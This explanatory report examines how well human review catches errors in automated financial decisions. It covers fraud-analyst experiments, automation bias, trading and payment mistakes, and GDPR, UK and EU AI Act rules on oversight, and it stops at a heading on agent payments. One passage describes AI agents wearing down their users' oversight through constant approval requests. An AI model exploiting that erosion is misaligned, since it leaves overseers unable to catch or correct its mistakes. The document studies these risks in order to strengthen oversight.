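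Extra reviewers add much less protection when they share a misunderstanding. If two reviewers each miss 10% of errors, only 1% get past both when they miss them independently, but 10% do when they miss the same ones. The manager's approval at Citibank added almost no protection because he had the same mistaken belief about the settings as the people whose work he was checking.

An automatic check that compared the outgoing payment with the money Revlon had sent would have stopped the payment, because Revlon had sent only enough for the interest. Showing the total on the final screen might also have worked, though the Citigroup trader clicked past a screen that showed the total.

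In both failures, ordinary software, not AI, carried out what people had told it to do. But a person who approves an AI system's output also depends on what a screen shows them and may not understand what a click will do. The two cases can't show how often review fails, because mistakes that reviewers catch rarely end up in court or in a regulator's notice. Experiments are more useful for that.

### What fraud analysts miss

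Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, tested three professional fraud analysts on past purchases that an online retailer's fraud model had been unsure about. Half of the purchases were fraudulent. The analysts first saw only the details of each purchase, then also the model's score, and finally also an explanation listing the six factors that had moved the score most.

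The score made the analysts faster but lowered their accuracy from 62% to 51%, about the same as tossing a coin. With explanations, accuracy rose to between 57% and 60%.

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) tested the same three analysts again, and this time the score improved their accuracy. In this follow-up, 15% of the purchases were fraudulent, the same rate as among the cases the retailer sent for review. The analysts could also pass a case to a senior colleague, as they could at work.

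| What the analysts saw | Correct decisions | Frauds caught | Honest purchases refused | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021: purchase details only | 62% | 36% | 16% | 60 seconds |
| 2021: details and score | 51% | 25% | 20% | 45 seconds |
| 2021: details, score and explanation | 57–60% | 26–31% | 10–13% | 43–50 seconds |
| 2022: purchase details only | 77% | 49% | 19% | 79 seconds |
| 2022: details and score | 82% | 49% | 12% | 51 seconds |
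| 2022: details, score and explanation | 81–83% | 38–41% | 8–12% | 58–67 seconds |

The second experiment is the better guide. Half the purchases in the first were fraudulent, and analysts who are used to seeing mostly honest purchases will probably refuse too few in such a sample, so the first experiment may have made them look worse than they were. It also had fewer cases with the score, 200 against 500 in the second.

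But even in the second experiment, the score did not help the analysts catch more fraud. They became more accurate because they refused fewer honest purchases. Amarasinghe and colleagues estimated that the score cut the revenue the retailer would lose through wrong decisions only from 9.5% to 8.9% of the possible total, a difference that could easily be due to chance. As at the imaginary bank, accuracy is a poor measure, because someone who approved every purchase would have been right about 85% of the time, more often than the analysts in any version.

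The explanations made the analysts slower and more confident but did not improve their performance. Explanations made of randomly chosen factors led to about the same performance as real ones. These results cast doubt on the idea that a reviewer can oversee a model once its outputs are explained, at least with explanations of this kind.

Both experiments have limits. Three analysts is a very small sample, and they saw the versions in a fixed order, so practice may explain some of the changes. The cases were also deliberately difficult, but those are the cases that banks send to people. The results suggest that some common assumptions about reviewers are too optimistic. The Brazilian payment simulation, for example, assumed that analysts stop 85% of frauds in which a thief has taken over an account. A bank applying the hold rule without data on its own staff would do better to start with an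 assumed catch rate of 50%.

### Overseeing a biased model

Some errors are visible only as a pattern across many cases, as when a model favours men. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues studied this for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

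The researchers recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for a job, and played a game in which they chose how much of a loan to repay. The researchers then trained two kinds of model to predict how applicants would perform. The "generic" models used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, while the "fair" models used neither attribute.

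Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and could earn more if the people they chose performed well. About a third had no AI advice, a third had advice from a fair model, and a third had advice from a generic one. The researchers told the last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

Without AI, the professionals favoured women. With the fair model this preference disappeared, and with the generic model they favoured men instead. The generic model also led to discrimination against Italians. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one.

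The professionals did not follow either model very closely. Even when a model clearly favored one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call the problem algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The professionals often overrode the models, but partly to suit their own preferences. Weak influence can still matter over many decisions. If a model raised a man's chance of being chosen over an equally good woman from 50% to 55%, employers would pick 550 men and 450 women in 1,000 such choices.

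The experiment is a harsh test in one respect, because it paid people for picking good performers but not for being fair. Most would have earned more by following either model completely. An employer could reward people differently, though many lenders also pay staff for results. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals generally put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

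Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when the people were better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better. A bank therefore can't assume that adding a human reviewer to a good model will improve decisions.

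### Why reviewers miss errors

Rarity is one cause of missed errors that researchers have measured well, though not in banks. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for a tool among other objects on a screen. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the screens contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. People who rarely find anything seem to give up looking sooner. The percentages won't carry over to payment review, which is a different task, but fraud is also rare, so an analyst has the same reason to expect to find nothing.

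*Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is well documented elsewhere. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some participants in a simulated flying task a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those participants did worse than people without the aid. They missed events that the aid failed to point out, and sometimes followed its wrong advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it.

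The evidence from finance is less clear. The analysts in the 2021 fraud experiment did worse when they saw the model's score, which looks like automation bias. But Jesus and colleagues found that the analysts also agreed with one another less when they saw the score, and they should have agreed more if they had all been deferring to it. The researchers measured agreement on only a small set of purchases, so this doesn't settle whether automation bias was the cause.

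*Alert fatigue* means that people stop paying attention to warnings after seeing too many that don't matter. It is a plausible explanation for the trader who dismissed 646 warnings at once, and for the staff at Knight Capital who left automatic error messages unread, but nobody measured fatigue in either case. The regulators did document bad design. In 2018 Citigroup lost $2.7 million after a monitoring desk overlooked a rejected order until the market had closed. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that the desk's system did not rank alerts by size or urgency, so staff worked through them one after another. Even a rested, attentive person could miss an important alert that way.

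*Loss of skill* takes longer to appear. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation leaves people to handle the hardest situations while taking away the routine work that kept them in practice. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) supports this with evidence from experienced doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, they found a precancerous growth in 28% of patients before AI was introduced and in 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed to the drop.

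Fraud analysts could lose skill in a similar way. If a model releases all the ordinary payments, new analysts never learn what ordinary payments look like. This is an inference from other fields, and measuring the loss of skill would require periodically testing analysts without the model.

### Can a requirement for human oversight do harm?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies technology and public policy, examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. These policies assume that people can spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes. Green concludes from the research that people mostly can't do this reliably.

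If he is right, requiring oversight may do more harm than good. An agency that wants to use a flawed algorithm can promise its critics that a person will check every decision. That promise makes the algorithm look safe, so people may accept a system they might otherwise have rejected. When something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the algorithm can blame the employee who approved the decision. Gaube and colleagues share part of this concern, and warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do it.

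Green wants to reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review its case. Walter (2023) makes a similar proposal for the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Regulators would test whether oversight prevents harm, and would not rely on it where it fails.

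Other sources put more faith in human reviewers. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), says people increasingly see human involvement as a necessary safeguard against biased or mistaken automated decisions. HIIG, a German research institute, concludes from a case study of lending that human judgment is indispensable in ambiguous cases. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's interviews also believed they were better than AI at judging individual circumstances. That may be true when they have information the model lacks, but the fraud experiments suggest it is much less true when they look at the same data.

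Green's worry about blame applies less well to the Citigroup case. The trader made the original mistake, but regulators fined the firm, mainly because its controls were weak. By holding the firm responsible, regulators can stop it from shifting the blame to the employee who made the mistake. Green's argument about false reassurance is harder to answer, because few firms publish how many errors their reviewers catch.

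Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing AI makes people worse at overseeing it. An agent may take dozens of steps to complete a task, producing plans, reasoning and results faster than anyone can read them. It keeps asking its user for permission to continue, and the user, who mainly wants the task done, gets used to saying yes. Over time, users also do less of the work themselves, so they become less able to recognise a mistake.

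They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on people's reactions to them, so careless approvals could train a system to repeat its mistakes.

Mitchell and colleagues draw on research in many fields and on programmers' accounts of working with agents, but offer no new measurements. Each step in the decline they describe is plausible, and several have some evidence behind them, but nobody has yet shown the whole decline in one group of reviewers over time, in finance or elsewhere. Mitchell and colleagues still support oversight. They want developers to build in pauses at important points, and employers to rotate reviewers and keep their skills in practice.

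### What makes review work better

Reducing false alerts is probably the best place to start. As in the staffing example, it cuts the workload and makes real frauds a larger share of the alerts. The visual search experiments suggest that reviewers would then miss fewer frauds. The most important alerts also need to come first. A line showing the correct total at the top of the Citigroup trader's screen would have been more useful than 711 warnings about individual shares.

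A bank can also plant test cases, which are invented frauds that look like real ones but move no money. Airports do this by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans of luggage. In later experiments, Wolfe and other colleagues found that short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback helped people miss fewer rare targets afterwards. Test cases also give the bank the catch rate it needs for the hold rule. If an analyst catches 25 of 50 planted frauds, the true rate is probably between about 36% and 64%. Catching 100 of 200 narrows the range to between 43% and 57%. At five minutes each, 200 cases would take about 17 hours, which seems worthwhile because the hold rule depends on the catch rate.

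More time helps only if people use it to think. The fraud analysts took longer when they had explanations, and did no better. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that push people to think, such as making them decide before they see the AI's suggestion. People relied on wrong suggestions less with these designs than with simple explanations. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so a firm that chooses software by staff preference may pick a less effective one. When a payment is on hold, the bank could show the analyst the customer's history before the fraud score. This would take some extra time, so it wouldn't be possible for a card payment at a till.

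An analyst who wrongly stops a payment may face an angry customer the same day, while one who releases a fraud may never hear about it, so releasing is the easier choice. Paying analysts for every override would encourage them to stop too many payments, since most flagged payments are legitimate. It makes more sense to reward correct decisions, with the planted cases as part of the score. There is some evidence that this kind of accountability works. When Skitka, Mosier and Burdick repeated their flying experiment and told some participants they would have to answer for their accuracy or overall performance, those participants made fewer errors from trusting the aid.

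Scoring individual cases is not enough when decisions may be biased. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), the full report on their experiment, recommends monitoring the combined results of people and AI, giving decision-makers data about their own biases, and telling them when they should override a recommendation. The experiment did not test these measures.

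Hard blocks have the clearest evidence in their favour, at least for simple errors. Citigroup's mistaken order was subject to both kinds of control, and the hard blocks stopped $248 billion of it while the soft warnings stopped nothing. But a firm can only block errors it can define in advance, such as an order that is far too large or a payment that exceeds the money received for it. It can't use a fixed limit to distinguish a customer's £400 payment to a builder from one to a fraudster.

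People also have to keep the limits at the right level. Citigroup had a control that suspended sales of a share once its price moved by 5%. Staff raised the limit to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets unusually volatile, and nobody reviewed it until after the trader's mistake more than two years later.

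## Which financial decisions still suit human review?

Human review suits decisions that are slow, few and important, provided the reviewer can get information the model doesn't have. Large company payments and changes to a fraud model usually fit that description, while card purchases and fast trading orders almost never do. Loan refusals and account freezes fall in between, so a person should review some of them, or review them later.

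### Five tests

Five questions help to decide whether a person should review a decision before it takes effect:

- **Time:** can someone review the case properly before the deadline?
- **Reversibility:** would a wrong decision do harm that is hard to undo?
- **Stake:** how much could someone lose?
- **Knowledge:** does the reviewer know, or can they find out, something the model does not?
- **Volume:** can the available staff handle the number of cases?

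Some decisions must be made too quickly for human review, because a competitor will trade against an outdated price long before anyone has read it. Other decisions are fast only because a firm chose to speed them up. *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, by Freas, Werry and Simon, describes an insurer that cut its time for a quick quote from one to three business days to about 45 seconds. Customers probably like this, but the insurer could bring back human review if it found that staff had been catching important errors.

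Reversibility depends on whether the harm can be undone, as well as the decision. A bank can lift an account freeze in seconds, but it can't give a customer back the flat they lost because their rent payment failed. Reversibility also helps determine what software should do while a case waits for a person, which is usually whatever is easiest to undo. For example, a bank can release a held payment at any time but may never recover one it has sent.

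A payment that is small to a bank can matter a great deal to the customer, as when a refused £400 payment was that month's rent. Small errors also affect many customers when payment volumes are high. The imaginary bank in the staffing example handles 100 payments a second, or 8.64 million a day. If a new fraud threshold causes it to wrongly refuse one more payment in 10,000, it will turn away 864 more honest payments every day. Approving the threshold is therefore a much bigger decision than reviewing any one of those payments.

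Firms seem most likely to neglect the knowledge test. The professional fraud analysts in the experiments missed at least half the frauds while looking at much the same data as the model. A reviewer who can phone the customer, read the contract or ask a supplier about an invoice has a better chance of correcting the model. Sometimes the reviewer knows the purpose of a transaction. A portfolio manager may know that a pension fund needs cash next month for a reason that doesn't appear in market data.

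Firms can often make human review manageable by reviewing fewer cases. Suppose a company pays 2,000 invoices a month, 20 of them for more than £100,000. Spending ten minutes on each invoice would take 333 hours, about two full-time jobs. Spending half an hour on each of only the 20 largest would take ten hours and might cover most of the money.

### When the tests conflict

Time and volume determine whether a person can review a decision before it takes effect, but whether the review is worthwhile depends on how easily the decision can be undone, how much is at stake and what the reviewer knows. A low-stakes decision that is easy to undo doesn't need a reviewer, even when there is time for one.

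If there is too little time for review, the firm can delay the decision, provided that the delay does less harm than a mistake. Otherwise, people have to set limits beforehand or correct mistakes afterward. If there are too many cases to review, the firm can select those where a review prevents the most harm for its cost, as the hold rule does for payments.

High stakes are a poor reason to add a reviewer who has no useful knowledge. For example, the three people who handled Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders all had the same misunderstanding. In such cases, the firm should give the reviewer better information or rely on an automatic check.

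The hardest decisions are large, irreversible and urgent. A firm can avoid many of them by capping what software may do by itself and having a person review anything above the cap. The firm will sometimes miss a good trade or delay a legitimate payment as a result. Limiting the possible loss is usually worth these drawbacks, since nobody can promise that a reviewer will catch a $444 billion mistake in a few seconds.

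### Ten decisions compared

The table applies the tests to ten common decisions. It describes typical cases, so a firm with unusual volumes or deadlines might reasonably choose differently.

| Decision | Fitting oversight | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Card authorisation | Human in command sets the thresholds; contestability afterwards | The customer is waiting, and most purchases are small. Customers can dispute a charge later. |
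| Single order in fast trading | Human in command sets pre-trade controls; human on the loop has a kill switch | The price may be out of date within microseconds. Limits cap the loss without waiting for anyone. |
| Large company payment | Human in the loop, plus a second person who checks different evidence | These payments are few and hard to recover, and staff can phone the supplier. |
| Fraud-alert investigation | AI in the loop selects cases; an analyst decides while the payment is on hold | The analyst can question the customer, but only some payments are worth delaying. |
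| Money-laundering report | AI in the loop raises alerts; human in the loop decides whether to report | An investigator has time to look for an innocent explanation, and the customer may never learn of the report. |
| Account freeze or closure | Software may freeze at once, but a person must soon confirm it; human in the loop for closure | Stolen money can leave within minutes. The harm to an honest customer grows by the day. |
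| Loan refusal | Contestability for every refusal; human in the loop for large or borderline loans | The applicant may know that the data are wrong, and most loans can wait a day. |
| Insurance claim | Software may pay small, simple claims; human in the loop for refusals and large claims | Wrongly paying a small claim costs little. Wrongly refusing treatment can do lasting harm. |
| Large portfolio change | Human in the loop | The change takes days anyway, and reversing it is expensive. |
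| Change to a model or its limits | Human in the loop, independent of the developers | One approval affects every later decision, and there is time to test. |

The entry for insurance claims requires less human review than the Financial Stability Board's suggestion that health insurance claims may suit a human in the loop. Half an hour of an employee's time may cost as much as paying a £60 claim by mistake. But if a claim is refused, the patient may go without treatment, and their doctor can often explain why they need it. Human review of refusals therefore protects patients at a fraction of the cost of reviewing every claim.

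Investigators have to check a suspected case of money laundering before the bank reports it. In many countries, a bank isn't allowed to tell customers that it has reported them to the authorities, so they can't contest the report. A model may flag someone who receives a large sum for the first time after selling a house, but an investigator can look for the sale documents.

Large portfolio changes more clearly suit human review. Suppose a pension fund moves £200 million from shares into bonds, and trading costs and price effects come to 0.2% of the amount each time. Making and then reversing the change would cost about £800,000, even if market prices didn't otherwise move. A few hours of a manager's time costs far less. Execution algorithms can still handle the thousands of small orders that follow.

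### A loan refusal

In Germany, a lender refused a loan to a woman known in court papers as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private company that gives lenders scores for how likely people are to repay. To calculate a score, SCHUFA assigns a person to a group with similar characteristics and assumes they will behave as the group has.

*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union, describes OQ's attempts to challenge this. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and asked it to erase some entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods but, citing trade secrecy, refused to say which factors it had used or how much weight each carried. It added that the lenders made the actual decisions. In October 2018, OQ complained to the regional data protection authority, which rejected the complaint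 in June 2020. The court's ruling came more than five years after she first complained.

The German court that heard OQ's appeal found that banks almost always refused loans to consumers with low scores. A bank employee who saw only the score could have added very little, but a reviewer who could see the entries behind it, hear why OQ thought some were wrong and ask SCHUFA to check them would have had a real chance of finding an error.

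Such reviews can require few staff. Suppose a lender refuses 300 applications a day and a proper review takes 15 minutes. Reviewing every refusal would take 75 hours, or about 11 employees working seven hours each. If one refused applicant in ten asked for a review, one employee could nearly manage them all. The applicants who asked would tend to have something new to say, so the reviews would also be more useful.

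Reviewing only on request can miss mistaken refusals, because some applicants don't know their data are wrong and others assume complaining is pointless. The lender should also review a random sample of refusals. It should compare results across groups too, since a bias against women, for example, may be invisible in any single file.

Reviewers also need the original documents. Freas and colleagues report that staff at a midsize bank used to spend more than a day writing the first draft of a credit proposal, and that generative AI cut this to 15 minutes. But about one in five of the financial figures it extracted needed correcting. If the errors were independent, a draft with ten extracted figures would have all ten right only about 11% of the time. A reviewer who approved loans from the drafts alone would often be relying on a wrong figure.

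### An account freeze

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has published draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM). *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) gives the example of software that freezes a bank account because of possible fraud. The ICO says such a freeze can be a significant decision because it affects the person's finances and may cause further problems elsewhere. The same freeze might barely affect a customer with two other accounts. The ICO advises firms to protect everyone unless they can confidently tell who will suffer.

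Freezing an account may have to be automatic, but a person can decide whether to keep it frozen. In the Brazilian fraud described earlier, the victims' money left the accounts that received it within two to four minutes, so an analyst who needed ten would have been too late. Once an account is frozen, the money stays there and a person has time to review the case.

That person should not take too long. Suppose one frozen account in five holds stolen money, each correct freeze saves a victim £2,000, and each day without an account costs an honest customer £30. Five freezes would save £2,000 in the first few minutes, then cost the four honest customers a total of £120 a day, so after 17 days they would have done more harm than good. The real limit is probably much shorter, because a missed rent or wage payment can cost far more than £30.

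One solution is for the freeze to end automatically unless a person confirms it within a set time. Brazil's 72-hour blocks on suspicious incoming payments work somewhat like this. The bank needs enough staff to meet the deadline, though, or thieves will get the money whenever the queue is long. The bank can also freeze only the suspicious money. If it suspects one incoming payment of £2,000, blocking that sum and leaving the customer's wages alone makes a mistake much easier to repair.

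Reviewers are useful here because suspicious patterns can have innocent explanations. Freas and colleagues describe a digital bank whose facial recognition tool also compares the backgrounds of customers' photographs. This has helped the bank identify people who control accounts used to move stolen money. The comparison takes seconds, but matching backgrounds might only mean that two sisters opened their accounts in the same kitchen, which a reviewer could establish with a phone call.

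Closing an account is rarely urgent once the bank has frozen it. The bank can hear the customer's explanation first, and a person should decide whether to close it.

### Slow decisions in fast systems

Even if software decides on every card purchase or trading order, people can still decide whether to release the software, what limits it works within, when to restart it after a failure and how to compensate anyone it has harmed. People don't have to make any of these decisions as fast as the software makes its own.

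Deciding whether to release a model still suits human review. Freas and colleagues describe a large bank that built a machine-learning trading model and expected it to beat the simpler one it already used, but it did not do so consistently in tests. Its training data differed from live data, and its complexity made it harder to evaluate. The bank postponed the release and kept the old model. Staff could take as long as they needed to weigh this evidence, which no trader could have done for the model's orders.

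People can review fraud rules in the same way. At another large bank, an AI system monitors more than 80 million signals a day and proposes new fraud detection rules, which people review before the bank uses them. A reviewer can test a proposed rule on last month's purchases and count how many legitimate ones it would have refused. The system now produces 75% of the bank's card fraud rules. It helped cut fraud losses by more than 20% in the first half of the bank's 2026 financial year, compared with a year earlier, although this figure doesn't measure how much the human review contributed.

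The Financial Stability Board recommends that firms have an AI system monitored by staff who did not design or develop it. Developers know the system best, but they may be slow to suspect their own work. Limits also need an independent check and, preferably, an expiry date. With an expiry date, the 15% price limit Citigroup set during the pandemic might have returned to 5% automatically.

Restarting a system usually deserves more thought than stopping it. An unnecessary stop may interrupt business for a few minutes, but restarting before anyone understands the fault can repeat the original loss. It therefore makes sense that European trading rules let software switch off a strategy but require a designated person to switch it back on.

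Redress can take even longer. A customer who disputes a card payment may need days to find a receipt, and the bank may need to ask the shop for its version of events. The reviewer then has information that was unavailable at the time of payment.

### GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Court of Justice of the European Union treats this as a general prohibition, which applies even if people never invoke the right.

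The prohibition has three exceptions. A firm may automate such a decision if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. When relying on a contract or consent, the firm must at least allow the person to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 therefore allows some loan refusals without prior human approval, though in many of these cases the applicant has a right to human intervention afterwards.

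In OQ's case, SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and the lender made the decision. The CJEU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in the law, because SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring if it made no decision, and the lender could not explain it without knowing how SCHUFA calculated the score.

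The CJEU did not say what percentage of refusals has to follow the score, which leaves some doubt about whether its ruling covers lenders whose staff depart from scores fairly often. The German court also seriously doubted that national law validly authorised SCHUFA's scoring, because that law regulated how firms used scores but not how they produced them.

The ruling concerned an outside agency, but its reasoning makes it risky for any firm to add a person merely to avoid Article 22. If the outcome almost always follows a score, having an employee sign the refusal may make little legal difference. This partly answers Ben Green's objection that human oversight can make a flawed algorithm look safe.

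### Britain's 2025 changes

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

Firms may now generally automate significant decisions if they provide safeguards. They must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* reports that the ICO calls the new approach "a right of challenge with safeguards".

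Stricter rules still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin. Firms also can't automate a significant decision if their legal basis for using the data is a "recognised legitimate interest", a purpose from a pre-approved list. Preventing crime is on that list, so a bank that wants to automate fraud freezes needs another legal basis.

The new law counts a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The ICO's draft guidance says the person involved should:

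- review the decision at a point where they can still affect the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- consider the relevant data and factors behind it.

Human reviewers should check every decision, because occasional spot checks leave the other decisions without any human involvement. Designing the system doesn't count as involvement in its decisions. A human in command may be the best protection against a faulty fraud model, but the ICO would still treat each significant decision the model makes as automated.

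The draft excludes some fixed rules. If a business decides which types of payment card to accept, the software that rejects the others is only applying a person's decision. But when software evaluates someone's behaviour and classifies them as a risk, the ICO considers that a decision by the system.

Under these criteria, a bank that freezes an account and has an analyst review the freeze an hour later has made an automated decision, however good the analyst is. That seems right, because the customer had no access to their money for that hour. The bank may still freeze the account if it has a valid legal basis and provides the safeguards. The same Act takes a similar approach to law enforcement bodies. They can make an automated decision without the usual safeguards if, for example, these would hinder preventing a crime, but a person must then meaningfully reconsider the decision as soon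 as reasonably practicable.

The details may change, because the ICO's guidance was still a draft in August 2026, after the consultation closed on 29 May, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). A separate code is to follow, and courts will have to take it into account. Ministers can also make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement. Clearer rules would help firms, since the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) found evidence that they apply the idea inconsistently.

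### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's human oversight duties apply to AI systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 14*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop the system safely.

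For most high-risk systems, Article 14 does not require a person to approve each result. A lender could let software refuse loans while staff monitor it and intervene when necessary. The exception is certain systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits, for which two people must confirm a result before anyone acts on it.

The duty about automation bias may achieve little on its own. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, a warning about discrimination did not stop a biased model from influencing the professionals.

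The Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness or produce their credit scores as high-risk. Recital 58, part of the Act's preamble, explains that these systems determine whether people can get money or essential services such as housing, electricity and telecommunications, and that they may continue old patterns of discrimination or create new ones.

Systems for detecting financial fraud are exempt. The recital gives no comparable explanation for this. One plausible reason is that detecting fraud is different from judging whether an honest person can repay. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) describe a typical fraud system as one that looks for forged identity documents or altered bank statements. Lawmakers may also not have wanted to slow down fraud checks that protect customers. The GDPR's preamble likewise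 mentions fraud prevention as a purpose for which the law may authorise automated decisions.

The exemption for fraud detection is fairly broad. Under the draft guidelines, a lender may also use a system's output when assessing creditworthiness, as long as the system's main intended use is fraud detection. Systems for detecting money laundering don't qualify for the exemption, because the Commission does not count money laundering as financial fraud. They still fall outside the high-risk category unless the bank also intends them for credit assessment.

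Life and health insurance has no such exemption, so a system that assesses risk or sets premiums for these policies is high-risk even if it also looks for fraud. Systems that only handle health insurance claims fall outside the category. So do systems that decide how much an investor may borrow against their existing securities, since the Commission doesn't consider such loans essential.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the duties for credit and insurance systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. Under the draft guidelines, a credit system already on the market by the deadline won't have to comply unless its design changes significantly. A lender could therefore use an older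 model for years without meeting Article 14, though the GDPR would still apply.

### Singapore and the United States

Supervisors elsewhere rely more on guidance about how firms should manage their models. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued final guidelines on 7 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. They cover all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including agents. The parts on oversight and risk management apply from October 2027, and the parts on life-cycle controls apply from October 2028.

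Under the version MAS proposed in November 2025, firms would assess each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how heavily they rely on it. Fintech News Singapore reports that their controls, including human oversight, would be proportionate to the result. Impact is close to the stake test, and reliance is a useful addition because a mistake matters more when no other evidence enters the decision.

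The *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators issued on 17 April, also matches controls to risk but is narrower. The Federal Reserve expects it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance covers conventional machine learning and excludes generative AI and agents, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. It would cover a large US bank's fraud-scoring model but not an agent that proposed new rules for detecting fraud.

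The American guidance is also weaker. One of the three regulators, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, said that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", as Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) notes. The regulators withdrew their main guidance from 2011, along with a 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models and a 2021 statement on money-laundering models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). US banks are now freer to decide which decisions need a person. They could make more sensible choices than a uniform rule would, but that depends on them measuring how well their reviewers perform.

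### How well do the legal lines fit the tests?

The laws fit the stake test best. The GDPR and the British rules depend on how seriously a decision affects someone, and the AI Act singles out credit because people need it for housing and other essentials. But these laws protect only individuals. If the builder from the earlier example trades as a limited company, the company has no right under Article 22 when a bank's software refuses it a loan, even if the refusal puts the builder out of work.

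The law only partly fits the knowledge test. The right to give one's point of view is valuable because it can bring the reviewer information that the model lacked. But neither Article 22 nor Article 14 requires a firm to show that its reviewers find errors. The Financial Stability Board recommends that firms assess this, but its recommendations aren't binding.

Under these laws, whether a firm may automate a decision depends little on how quickly it must decide or how many cases it has. This causes few problems in Britain, where a firm that can't review every case may usually automate the decision and offer a review afterwards. In the EU, the decision must first fall within one of the three exceptions, which is harder for a new kind of decision that no contract clearly requires and no law yet authorises.

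The AI Act is least suited to account freezes. The Commission's draft guidelines count a bank account as an essential service when a bank assesses someone's creditworthiness before providing one. But a system that freezes an account over suspected fraud isn't high-risk, although either decision can leave the customer unable to pay rent. Yet under the same guidelines, software that flags a sickness benefit application as possibly fraudulent is high-risk even if a person investigates every flag, because the flag can delay or stop the payment. That reasoning would also apply to many account freezes.

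Complaints are another weak spot. Under the draft guidelines, software that handles complaints about loan refusals isn't high-risk if it does not reassess the applicant's creditworthiness. So a lender could have to meet Article 14 for the system that refuses a loan but not for the one that sorts the appeals, even though appeals are where a person with new information can do the most good. The GDPR would often still entitle the applicant to human intervention, but only if the complaint reached a person with the power to change the result.

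## What changes when AI agents trade and pay for people?

When an AI agent shops or trades for someone, that person often isn't there to approve each transaction. Instead, they approve a *mandate* beforehand, which lets the agent act within stated limits. A customer might let an agent spend up to £80 a week on groceries and see each order only when it arrives.

People gave similar permissions long before AI. A standing order pays a landlord the same sum every month, so the customer knows exactly what the bank will do. A fund manager may trade with a client's money within agreed limits, and is a professional whom the client can hold responsible. An AI agent, by contrast, may choose the shop, the product, the price and the moment, and it usually relies on a language model, which can misread an instruction in ways that are hard to predict.

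When an AI agent makes the payments, the customer is no longer a human in the loop for each one and becomes something closer to a human in command. Banks also lose a safeguard. They can currently ask a customer to confirm a payment that looks risky, but a customer who is asleep while the agent shops won't answer until morning.

### How an agent buys something under AP2

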